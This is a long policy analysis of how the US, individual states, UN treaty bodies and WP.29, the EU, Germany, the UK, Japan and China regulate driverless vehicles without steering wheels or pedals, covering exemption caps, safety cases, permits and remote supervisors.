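If NHTSA postponed the brake amendment, as AAMVA wants, manufacturers would still need exemptions, and an exemption covers only 2,500 vehicles a year. Since 2017, manufacturers have been asking Congress to raise that limit. Both chambers have considered bills to do so, but none has become law. The states decide whether a car with federal permission may carry passengers.

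### Why makers want a higher cap

A two-year exemption allows 5,000 vehicles, more than Waymo's fleet in October 2026. A company could therefore run a taxi service in several cities under the cap, but it could not build the vehicles cheaply. If a maker spent $500 million designing a purpose-built vehicle and equipping a factory, the cost would be $100,000 per vehicle over 5,000 vehicles, before parts and labour. It would be about $1,100 per vehicle over 450,000, the most that one House proposal of 2026 would have allowed under a single exemption.

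Competitors that keep the controls have no such limit, and neither does a maker that certifies its own car, unless NHTSA rejects the certificate.

The cap will matter less as NHTSA amends its standards. If the agency finishes in 2027 or 2028, a higher cap passed in 2027 might help makers for only about a year. It might help for longer where the agency leaves a provision unchanged, as it may with the one affecting Zoox's window glass. This may be why the newer bills give so much space to other matters, mainly software safety and state powers.

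### The bills of 2017

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. It would have let each maker put 25,000 exempted vehicles on the road in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. It would also have barred states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of an automated driving system.

A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, four weeks later, with lower caps that started at 15,000 and rose to 40,000 and then 80,000. Both bills left out vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds, as the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had wanted.

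The AV START Act never reached a vote of the full Senate. Its sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. In March 2018 five Democrats, among them Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, wrote that they could not support it as drafted because it would displace state rules even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones. Later that month an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

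Trial lawyers objected separately that the bill did not forbid forced arbitration, in which a company's terms of service send an injured rider's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In December 2018 the sponsors made a last, unsuccessful attempt to attach the bill to year-end legislation, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Two House bills in 2026

In February 2026 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up two bills that would have freed makers from the cap by different means.

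The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) would have kept and expanded the exemption system. The version that the subcommittee forwarded on 10 February would have raised the limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000 and allowed every exemption to run for up to five years (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026). NHTSA would have had to decide each complete application within a year, or the application would have counted as approved.

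NHTSA took 14 months to ask for public comment on GM's first petition. Under that default, the petition, if complete, would have been approved two months earlier. GM's petition for the Cruise Origin would have been approved by February 2023, eight months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Zoox's case took just over eleven months, so it would have met the deadline.

Under default approval, an exemption for 90,000 vehicles a year might also have come with no conditions, because the bill did not specify what terms would apply if the agency had not reached a decision. Current law, in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, lets the Secretary of Transportation grant exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate", and NHTSA's supervision of Zoox depends on such terms.

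The proposal was later dropped. The contents list of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated 19 May, has no section on exemptions. The full committee considered the bill on 21 May (ASA, *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act*, 2026) and approved it by 48 votes to 1 (Fleet Maintenance, *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*).

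The other bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), would have made the cap largely irrelevant. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have barred federal standards from requiring "manually operated controls and equipment intended only to support a human driver" in a vehicle that only a Level 4 or 5 ADS can drive. A vehicle that carries people would have to let them order the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition and then get out safely. These requirements would not apply to delivery vehicles with no occupants.

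A maker that met these terms could leave out the brake pedal without an exemption and build as many vehicles as it liked. The bill would also have resolved AAMVA's main complaint about the brake proposal, since every passenger would have a way to stop the car. The word "only" would probably have caused disputes, though. A brake pedal serves only a driver, but riders use outside mirrors too, so NHTSA could argue that it may still require mirrors.

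| Proposal | Exempted vehicles allowed per maker each year | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | 2,500 | In force |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | Passed the House |
| AV START Act, 2017 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 | Approved by a Senate committee |
| H.R. 7389, February 2026 text | 90,000 | Forwarded by a House subcommittee; exemption section gone by May |
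| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | No new figure; controls no longer required | Forwarded by a House subcommittee |

### What makers would give in return

In exchange, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have required a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The maker would have had to describe the ADS's hardware, software and ODD, analyse the hazards, and show how the ADS handles a list of tasks, including detecting pedestrians and school buses, obeying local traffic law and recognising when it is about to leave its ODD.

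A maker would need a safety case to sell an ADS vehicle, but it would not need NHTSA's approval of the case and would hand it over only when the agency asked. The maker would also choose the criteria for judging the ADS's performance. This would extend self-certification to software, and NHTSA would be relying on the good faith of companies whose certificates it has twice had to investigate. It would still be more than federal law requires now, because makers do not currently have to write down any argument that their driving software is safe.

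The bill required NHTSA to turn the safety-case duty into a formal standard by 30 September 2027. If the agency missed that date, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

Smaller provisions would also have let NHTSA allow companies to carry paying passengers while testing vehicles that do not meet the standards, with limits on numbers, mileage or revenue to keep a test from becoming a full launch. Zoox's demonstration permission had banned fares. Makers could also have disabled the wheel and pedals while the ADS was driving, provided a person could quickly regain control. That would deal with passengers who grab the wheel while leaving it in place.

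A separate highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set a firmer test for trucks and buses by requiring a safety case showing that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite the paper's title, only the House transportation committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. The bill would require a human operator on board vehicles that carry hazardous materials or mainly children. It would also count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time, so the legal limits on drivers' hours would apply to remote staff.

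### State powers and the 2026 bill

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have stopped states and cities from banning the sale of an ADS vehicle, or its introduction into interstate commerce, once its maker had developed a safety case. States could not have required their own crash reports, though they would have had access to a national database. States would have kept their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion.

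One difficult clause protected state authority over how vehicles operate, as long as that authority was "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of an ADS. California considers how well the ADS performs when it decides whether a driverless car may operate. A company denied a permit could have argued that the state was regulating performance. California could have replied that it was only setting terms for the use of its roads, not banning sales. The text supports both readings, so the courts would probably have had to decide.

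The clauses on congestion and insurance would have left cities more room to regulate than critics of the bill sometimes suggest. For example, a limit on the number of robotaxis downtown could qualify as congestion management, though a requirement that they have steering wheels would not.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

The subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), though she still expected the parties to agree eventually. By June the full committee had not reached an agreement, Peters and colleagues reported, and its leaders hoped to add the bill to the highway legislation.

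That legislation then stalled. The full House never voted on the BUILD America 250 Act, and Democrats won control of the chamber in November (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Congress has extended the existing transport programmes only to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

All of these bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The truck provisions have better prospects than the SELF DRIVE Act. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who will take over the transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act, although Davis, whose organisation campaigns for transport reform, thinks Larsen should discard it. The SELF DRIVE Act lost its leading Democrat and survived by a single vote in a Republican House, so a Democratic House is unlikely to revive it unchanged.

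### Who wants what

An industry group representing Waymo and other companies pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act despite union opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, argued that automated vehicles would save lives because human error causes most crashes. That argument supports developing good driving software, but does not by itself justify removing the controls. Companies also want different things from the bill. Waymo's cars already meet the standards, so it has more to gain from a single national rule than from a higher cap.

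Safety groups mainly object to raising the cap before NHTSA sets standards for driving software. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, has long held this position. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), in testimony to the subcommittee, expressed "grave concerns about the broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" in the SELF DRIVE Act. The safety groups' argument is strongest against the 2017 bills, which would eventually have allowed each maker 100,000 exempted vehicles a year (the House bill) or 80,000 (the Senate bill) without a safety case. It is weaker against the 2026 text, which requires a safety case, though nobody has to approve the case, which leaves it well short of a standard.

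The Teamsters and other transport unions want a human operator on board and oppose laws that make drivers unnecessary. They argue that an operator makes vehicles safer, but requiring one would also protect jobs, so manufacturers can easily dismiss the safety argument. The unions' interest in jobs doesn't make that argument wrong, and the truck bill's rules for school buses and hazardous loads partly reflect it.

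Trial lawyers worry about injured people's access to the courts. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) accused them of obstructing safer cars because they profit from crashes, but their worry also raises a legal issue. The 2026 bill would have preserved claims under the common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits, against a maker that had complied with the safety-case rule. But federal vehicle law already had a similar clause in 2000, when the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag in *Geier v. American Honda* because the suit conflicted with the purpose of a federal standard. If Congress barred any requirement for a brake pedal, a maker could try the same defence against a rider who blamed an injury on the missing pedal.

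Disability organisations have reasons to support cars without controls, since blind passengers cannot use a steering wheel. The AV START Act would have prevented states from using driver licensing to keep disabled people out of fully automated cars. Disability rights groups, cyclists and road safety organisations supported Zoox's exemption, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. But a car without a driver has nobody to help a passenger in a wheelchair, so access depends on the vehicle's design.

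### California drops its wheel requirement

California was the first state to consider requiring manual controls by law. In December 2015 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published draft rules for public use of self-driving cars. The rules would have required a licensed driver on board who could take over, and therefore a steering wheel and pedals. Google objected because its prototype had no steering wheel or pedals.

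California soon made exceptions. A 2016 law allowed a trial in Contra Costa County of low-speed shuttles that had no steering wheel, brake pedal or operator. In 2017 the DMV proposed rules, which took effect in April 2018, that allow driverless cars, including cars without manual controls if they meet the federal standards or have a federal exemption. California left NHTSA to decide whether a car needs manual controls, but it still regulates how the car operates without a driver. A company must maintain a communication link with the car, give police a plan for dealing with it and show that the ADS can operate without a driver.

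In April 2025 the DMV proposed further revisions, including powers to limit a company's fleet size or operating area instead of suspending its whole permit.

Zoox therefore needs state permits as well as federal permission. To charge fares in California, a company needs a deployment permit from the DMV, which covers vehicle safety, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. At the end of July 2026, Zoox was still working with regulators in California and Nevada on paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. Paid rides began in Las Vegas within days.

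Nevada also divides the work between its DMV, which deals with the vehicles, and the Nevada Transportation Authority, which licenses companies that carry paying passengers in them. The Next Web's *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it* reported that Tesla asked to run 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas and that Nevada allowed 10. The article does not name the agency, but it was most likely the Transportation Authority, since the request concerned a taxi service. If so, a state agency limited Tesla to 1/250 of the federal cap, which does not apply to Tesla's self-certified cars.

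### Texas leaves it to the company

Texas took the opposite approach in 2017, when its legislature allowed cars to operate with no human on board and barred cities from regulating them. The cars must be insured, carry a recording device, be able to obey traffic law and comply with federal standards. For several years, a company that met these requirements needed no state permit to run a driverless taxi service.

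Under a 2025 law, companies must now obtain authorisation from the Texas DMV, largely by making written statements about their vehicles. The department can suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The process is still much less demanding than California's, because Texas does not test the automated driving system or review a detailed safety case before granting authorisation.

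If NHTSA made a final decision that the Cybercab does not comply with federal standards, Tesla would also have trouble meeting a condition of Texas law in Austin. Until then, the state can rely on Tesla's certificate of compliance.

A local government can keep driverless taxis out by not passing a law to admit them, as Washington, D.C., has done. Councilmember Charles Allen proposed to admit them with a cap of 200 vehicles per operator (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The bill would also have let the city limit how many vehicles each remote operator handles and given ride-hail drivers the right to bargain collectively. The transportation committee rejected the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

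### Who can stop a vehicle

Federal recall power covers every car in the country, but the process is slow. Before NHTSA can order a recall, it has to investigate, give the maker a chance to respond and reach a final decision, which the maker can contest in court. Most makers recall voluntarily before NHTSA orders them to. With Zoox, NHTSA can skip this process by issuing a stop order under the company's exemption.

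Suspending a state permit can be faster than a federal recall. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and the cars stopped carrying passengers. Cruise's federal recall followed in November. The suspension applied only in California, but Cruise halted driverless service elsewhere within days. Texas can now suspend an authorisation too, although its department has less information about each company to base a decision on.

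Cities can do little more than complain. In August 2023, San Francisco's officials opposed round-the-clock paid service by Cruise and Waymo, citing cars that had blocked fire crews, but the Public Utilities Commission approved it by three votes to one. In July 2026, the city took its complaints to Washington after Waymo cars had caused traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctioned in a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Since that month, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice gives the DMV a record but does not take the car off the road.

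Austin has even less power. In late 2025 its school district found that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses and asked the company to suspend service while children were boarding and getting off. Waymo declined, but it recalled the software in December, after NHTSA opened an investigation.

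## International rules: treaties, UN regulations and national laws

Even if Congress dropped every federal requirement for manual controls, the United States would still belong to a treaty that requires every vehicle to have a driver. Most countries have accepted that rule in one of two road-traffic conventions. Many also take their technical standards for steering, brakes and mirrors from a UN forum, and a growing number have their own laws on who may operate a driverless car. Outside the United States, the maker of a purpose-built vehicle may have to deal with all three.

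### The driver in the road-traffic treaties

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic (1949) and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) make it possible to drive across borders by requiring each member to admit foreign vehicles and driving permits and to keep its own traffic law in line with common rules. The United States and Japan belong only to the Geneva Convention, and Germany belongs only to the Vienna Convention. The United Kingdom and France belong to both, and mainland China belongs to neither.

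Article 8 of each treaty requires a vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Both treaties define a driver as a person. The duty of control led to doubts about whether ordinary driver-assistance systems were compatible with the Vienna Convention, and in 2013 OICA, the international association of car makers, proposed new wording, according to *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle-regulation documents. An amendment that took effect in 2016 settled the question by accepting systems that influence the driving if they meet international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off, but it still assumed that the car had a driver.

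A further amendment, Article 34bis, covers cars without a driver. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2020) published the proposed text, and the article took effect on 14 July 2022. It treats the driver requirement as "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical regulations, any applicable international agreement on vehicles, and the country's legislation on how such vehicles operate. The UK government (2021) explained in a memorandum that this lets members allow automated driving and still regulate its safety.

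Both conditions refer back to national law, so Article 34bis does not by itself permit driverless cars. In a country without legislation on driverless operation, the ADS has nothing to comply with, and cars still need drivers. The article also applies only within the territory of the country whose law the vehicle meets, so a robotaxi that satisfies only German law is not covered once it crosses into Poland.

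### What remains disputed

In its 2016 reply to Google, NHTSA named the ADS as the driver, so the ADS had to meet the requirements that mention a driver. Article 34bis treats the vehicle as if it had a driver but does not name one, so it is unclear who must carry out a driver's other duties. In an explanatory memorandum circulated for comment, the Finnish government (2021) describes the article as respecting the convention's substantive requirements. A driverless car must therefore still give way and stop at red lights.

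It is less clear how the duty to be able to control the vehicle applies when there is no driver. One reading is that it no longer applies, while a stricter one is that someone, perhaps a remote supervisor, must still be able to control the vehicle. The Vienna Convention also requires people involved in a crash to help the injured, which an empty car cannot do.

Article 34bis changed only the Vienna Convention, so the United States and Japan must rely on interpreting the older Geneva Convention of 1949. *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a journal article on the two conventions, sets out the strictest view, under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver. On that view, a Zoox robotaxi breaks the Geneva Convention on an ordinary trip, because its riders have no controls and its remote assistants do not drive. The article adds that a later treaty between some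 countries does not change their obligations to other countries under an earlier one. The United Kingdom has accepted Article 34bis, but it still has obligations to the United States and Japan under the 1949 convention.

The strict view has had little practical effect. Both conventions let members take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but none has done so over driverless cars, even though American and Chinese companies have carried passengers in them for years. The treaties could matter more in national courts. In some countries, including France and the Netherlands, treaties rank above ordinary statutes, so an injured person might argue that a permit for a driverless car was unlawful. A UN expert group began work in 2021 on a separate legal instrument for automated vehicles in traffic.

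### How UN vehicle regulations assumed a driver

A different UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), writes the technical rules for vehicles. It works under two main agreements, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan belong to the 1958 Agreement, under which members adopt UN Regulations by a qualified majority and recognise one another's type approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement, under which members adopt global technical regulations by consensus and each decides how to bring them into its own law.

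UN Regulation 79, on steering, never ruled out automation entirely. An older text of it on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, defines the steering control as a part that may operate "with or without direct intervention of the driver". But the regulation required that the driver be able to override assisted steering at any time, which nobody can do without a steering wheel. The braking regulation for passenger cars, 13-H, required that the driver be able to brake from the driving seat without letting go of the steering control. That rule is written for a car with a driving seat, a steering control and a person using both, although it does not mention a foot, unlike the American rule.

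In March 2026, WP.29 adopted an amendment to Regulation 79 that lets authorities approve vehicles without manual controls (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In June it adopted another 92 amendments, across 88 regulations, to make existing rules suitable for automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). WP.29 therefore dealt in one session with most of the provisions that NHTSA is amending a few at a time.

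The drafts change the rules for equipment that only a driver uses. A proposal on braking, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows a maker to disable the brake controls while the ADS is driving, and requires the car to pass warnings and detected faults to the ADS. It also allows special ways of applying the brakes when testing driverless vehicles, which NHTSA's brake proposal must also provide for. Another proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, suspends the requirements for mirrors and camera views while the ADS is driving.

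WP.29 also created two categories of driverless vehicles in November 2025, X for those that carry people and Y for those without occupants. The United States abstained when the members of the 1998 Agreement voted on them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). American law has no comparable category, so Zoox classed its robotaxi as an ordinary passenger car and the foot-control rule applied to it.

Crash protection rules for category Y, marker lamps and some electromagnetic tests remained open in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The expert groups also thought that urban shuttles and delivery robots might eventually need their own categories.

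### The 2026 regulation on automated driving systems

Amending the steering and braking rules makes it possible to approve a car without manual controls, but does not show that its software can drive. WP.29's first regulation for automated driving, Regulation 157 of 2020, covered only lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, with a driver ready to take over. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted rules for all automated driving systems, including those that need nobody on board. The rules are in two texts with almost the same technical content, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement.

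Regulation 185 will take longer to enter into force than the roughly one month that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported for the new rules. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, so no authority could yet approve a car under it in early December 2026.

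The global technical regulation does not bind a country until the country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 Agreement are expected to start that process, and that a member which cannot adopt the regulation tells WP.29 why in writing.

#### How the audit and the safety case work

The new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and the monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding hazards, approving software changes and investigating failures. It must cover the whole life of the ADS, and an auditor must examine it.

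The manufacturer then builds a safety case for the particular ADS. The evidence must come from simulation, a test track and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. After launch, it must monitor how the cars perform and report to the authorities, and each car must carry a device that records safety-relevant data.

A conventional pass-or-fail test for construction zones, which have caused problems for Waymo's cars, would put cones on a track and check that the car drives around them. Under the safety-case method, the company has to identify the kinds of construction zone that occur in the ODD, explain how the ADS handles each, and produce results from all three kinds of testing. The auditor looks for cases the company has missed. This method covers far more situations than a fixed test and is harder to game, but the result depends on how well the auditor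 understands the system.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance measure. It instead sets a goal, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as safety at least equivalent to that of a competent human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody had defined this human baseline. The objection is important because two authorities could read the same safety case, imagine different human drivers and reach opposite decisions.

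Mutual recognition makes such differences more serious. A car approved in one member country of the 1958 Agreement can enter the others, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the least demanding authority. The EU tightened its supervision of national authorities in 2018, after Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed type approval with software that cheated emissions tests. Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities, but in reply to a question from Switzerland, the United Kingdom said they apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country may therefore have to accept a safety case that its own officials are not qualified to assess.

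Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and AI, asked for the definition of road users to include animals. Some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later meeting. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things an ADS may encounter on the road.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but did not regard them as "definitive validation" of the technology. This caution was fair, since the rules had not yet led to a first approval.

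#### Vehicles without manual controls

*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of ADS feature under the new rules. One kind needs a fallback user, a person who can take over on request. The car must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, and it must stop by itself if nobody responds. The other kind needs no fallback user, and a car that uses it for whole trips can operate without a steering wheel. The 92 companion amendments and the March change to Regulation 79 allow the wheel and pedals to be left out.

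WP.29 therefore adopted requirements for the driving software and most of the changes for cars without controls in the same week. American critics of NHTSA's brake proposal wanted NHTSA to do much the same. But the UN and US approaches differ less than the timing suggests, because the UN rules leave the manufacturer to propose much of the evidence an authority will use to judge it.

The United States would find it hard to copy the UN method because its vehicle standards must by law be objective, and two auditors may well disagree about a safety case. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the UN draft conflicted with existing federal standards. The agency could adopt parts of the text, such as the reporting duties, more easily than the safety case. Congress could require a safety case by statute, as the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have done.

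### European Union

The EU set its own rules without waiting for WP.29. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, which EU law defines as one designed to move without any driver supervision. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles in predefined areas or on set "hub-to-hub" routes, as well as automated parking for cars that people otherwise drive themselves. Within these uses, a vehicle needs no driver's seat. Small shuttles without steering wheels had already run in several European towns under national test permits.

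The 2022 approvals are for small series, and the EU's general type-approval law limits a small series of passenger cars to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year across the Union. A company with two approved types could therefore put 3,000 vehicles a year on European roads, whereas the American cap on exempted vehicles applies to each manufacturer. In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the European Commission promised to relax the limit, beginning with automated parking, and to widen the permitted uses in 2026.

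A car can have an approval that is valid throughout the EU and still have nowhere to drive, because the regulation does not require member states to predefine any areas, routes or parking facilities.

The manufacturer has to describe its safety concept, submit to an audit and pass tests on a track and on the road. The regulation also suggests an optional target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Testing before launch cannot confirm that a vehicle meets such a target. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would log about 6.6 million hours in a year and, at the target rate, would cause about 0.66 deaths on average. A fleet with twice that death rate would still have about a 27% chance of causing no deaths that year. The authority therefore has to rely mostly on the company's argument and on less serious incidents.

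The regulation allows for a remote intervention operator where the manufacturer's safety concept depends on one. The operator can help the vehicle but may not drive it, and the ADS performs the driving task throughout. Riders must also have a way to ask the vehicle to stop.

### Germany and the technical supervisor

In 2021, a year before the EU regulation, Germany passed the Act on Autonomous Driving, which changed the Road Traffic Act to let vehicles drive without a human driver in approved areas. Each vehicle needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The authority responsible under state law must then approve the area where it will run, which may be a few bus routes or a whole city district. The law sets no limit on the number of vehicles.

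The law requires a technical supervisor in place of the driver. The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve a driving manoeuvre for it. The supervisor may be in a distant control room and does not have to watch each vehicle constantly. A 2022 ordinance added requirements for the supervisor's technical training.

If a delivery van blocks a lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, an autonomous vehicle first brings itself to a minimal risk condition, because it may not break traffic law on its own initiative. It then proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the vehicle carries it out by itself. Under SAE International's definitions, this is remote assistance, not remote driving.

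The law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must go to a minimal risk condition. It must also go to a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails.

Like any remote assistant, the supervisor cannot replace a driver's reflexes. The law therefore requires the vehicle itself to handle the whole driving task within its operating area, obey traffic law and avoid collisions. It also gives the vehicle's keeper duties that drivers once performed informally. Under the 2022 ordinance, the keeper must check the vehicle before each day's driving and inspect it thoroughly every 90 days.

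### United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in immediately. The Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The Act separates two kinds of feature. With a "user-in-charge" feature, a person in the vehicle must be in a position to take control, so the vehicle needs a steering wheel and pedals. That person is not responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over after a proper request. A "no-user-in-charge" feature works without such a person. The Act does not require manual controls in a vehicle that relies on this kind of feature for complete trips, but the vehicle must still meet British construction and type-approval rules, which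 draw on the UN regulations.

Nobody on board is responsible during a no-user-in-charge journey, so the Act requires a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the trip. A separate company, usually the maker or the software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A crash may still involve both companies, for example if the software stops a car in a live motorway lane and the operator takes ten minutes to notice.

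The Act also addresses the main weakness of letting companies write their own safety case by making it a criminal offence to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. Senior managers can be liable too, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

Most of this system is due to start operating in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward permits for small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. A taxi service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The companies that announced London services for 2026, including Waymo and the British developer Wayve, planned to use cars with conventional controls, so they did not need to test how British rules would treat a car without a steering wheel.

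### Japan

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation", which corresponds to Level 4 without a driver. An operator needs the transport ministry's approval of the vehicle's automated driving equipment and a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission must ask the municipality's mayor for an opinion. The ministry's benchmark for the equipment is that the ADS should not cause injury in crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, wording that also influenced the UN text.

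Under the Japanese rule, the operator must appoint a supervisor, who may be on board or at a remote post. The supervisor does not have to drive, but must end the automated operation if the remote monitoring equipment stops working properly.

The first permit went to a service in the town of Eiheiji in May 2023. Small electric carts ran at up to 12 kilometres per hour on about two kilometres of a former railway line, following a guide wire in the ground. That October one of them touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for more than four months.

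Japan can admit a particular vehicle without a steering wheel by relaxing its equipment standards for that vehicle, on conditions that preserve safety. Shuttle buses without steering wheels have carried passengers in the town of Sakai since 2020. At first, an attendant on board could drive them with a hand-held controller. The controller lets a person move the bus when needed, without installing controls that passengers could reach. It resembles the temporary controls that NHTSA has asked Tesla about, except that the Japanese authorities knew about it when they admitted the bus.

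### China

China has no national law that generally permits cars without a driver, and cities have done most of the licensing. They issue permits in stages, typically starting with tests that have a safety driver on board and ending with paid rides without one. The transport ministry's late-2023 guidance lets fully automated taxis rely on remote safety staff if the city government agrees, with at least one staff member for every three vehicles. None of the other national rules described here sets such a ratio.

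Regulators are more cautious about permits for cars sold to ordinary buyers. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC, for use on limited roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Like other Level 3 cars, both keep the steering wheel.

China's clearest rule on manual controls is a local one, Shenzhen's 2022 regulation. It requires cars up to and including Level 4 to have a manual driving mode and the equipment for it. Only fully automated cars, equivalent to Level 5, may omit the controls, and they may drive only on roads that the traffic police designate. Read literally, the regulation would keep a Cybercab or a Zoox robotaxi out of ordinary use, because both are Level 4. Baidu designed its RT6 robotaxi with a removable steering wheel but has run it with the wheel in place. Vehicles with no manual controls have mostly been delivery carts and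 small shuttles operating under special local permits.

By June 2026, China had finished drafting a mandatory national technical standard for automated driving systems and sent it for approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) on the state portal China.org.cn. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the standard will build on the global regulation and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. China's delegate told a UN working party the same in January. The standard uses fixed test scenarios alongside the broader UN method, so Chinese makers will probably have to meet more fixed pass criteria than European ones. It would not by itself change local rules such as Shenzhen's.

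### The systems compared

| System | Who approves | What the company must show | Who or what must be able to stop the vehicle | Numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, expected early 2027 | A national approval authority, for the ADS | An audited safety management system and a safety case, measured against a competent human driver | The ADS; a fallback user where the design needs one | No limit |
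| EU, 2022 rules | A national approval authority for the type; member states for the place | An audited safety concept and passed tests | The ADS, also at a rider's request; a remote operator where the design relies on one | 1,500 of each passenger car type a year |
| Germany | The KBA for the vehicle; the authority under state law for the area | That the vehicle can drive the area without a driver and stop safely by itself | The ADS and a technical supervisor | No fixed limit |
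| United Kingdom | The government for the vehicle and the operator's licence; local consent for taxis | Safe and legal driving, at least to the level of a careful and competent driver | The ADS; the licensed operator must respond to problems | No limit in the Act |
| Japan | The transport ministry for the equipment; the prefecture's commission for the operation | No foreseeable and preventable injury crashes, and a workable operating plan | The ADS and an appointed supervisor | Set by each permit |
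| China | The industry ministry for pilot models; cities for roads and services | A test record and a safety assessment | The ADS and safety staff, with at least one remote person for three taxis | Set by each permit |
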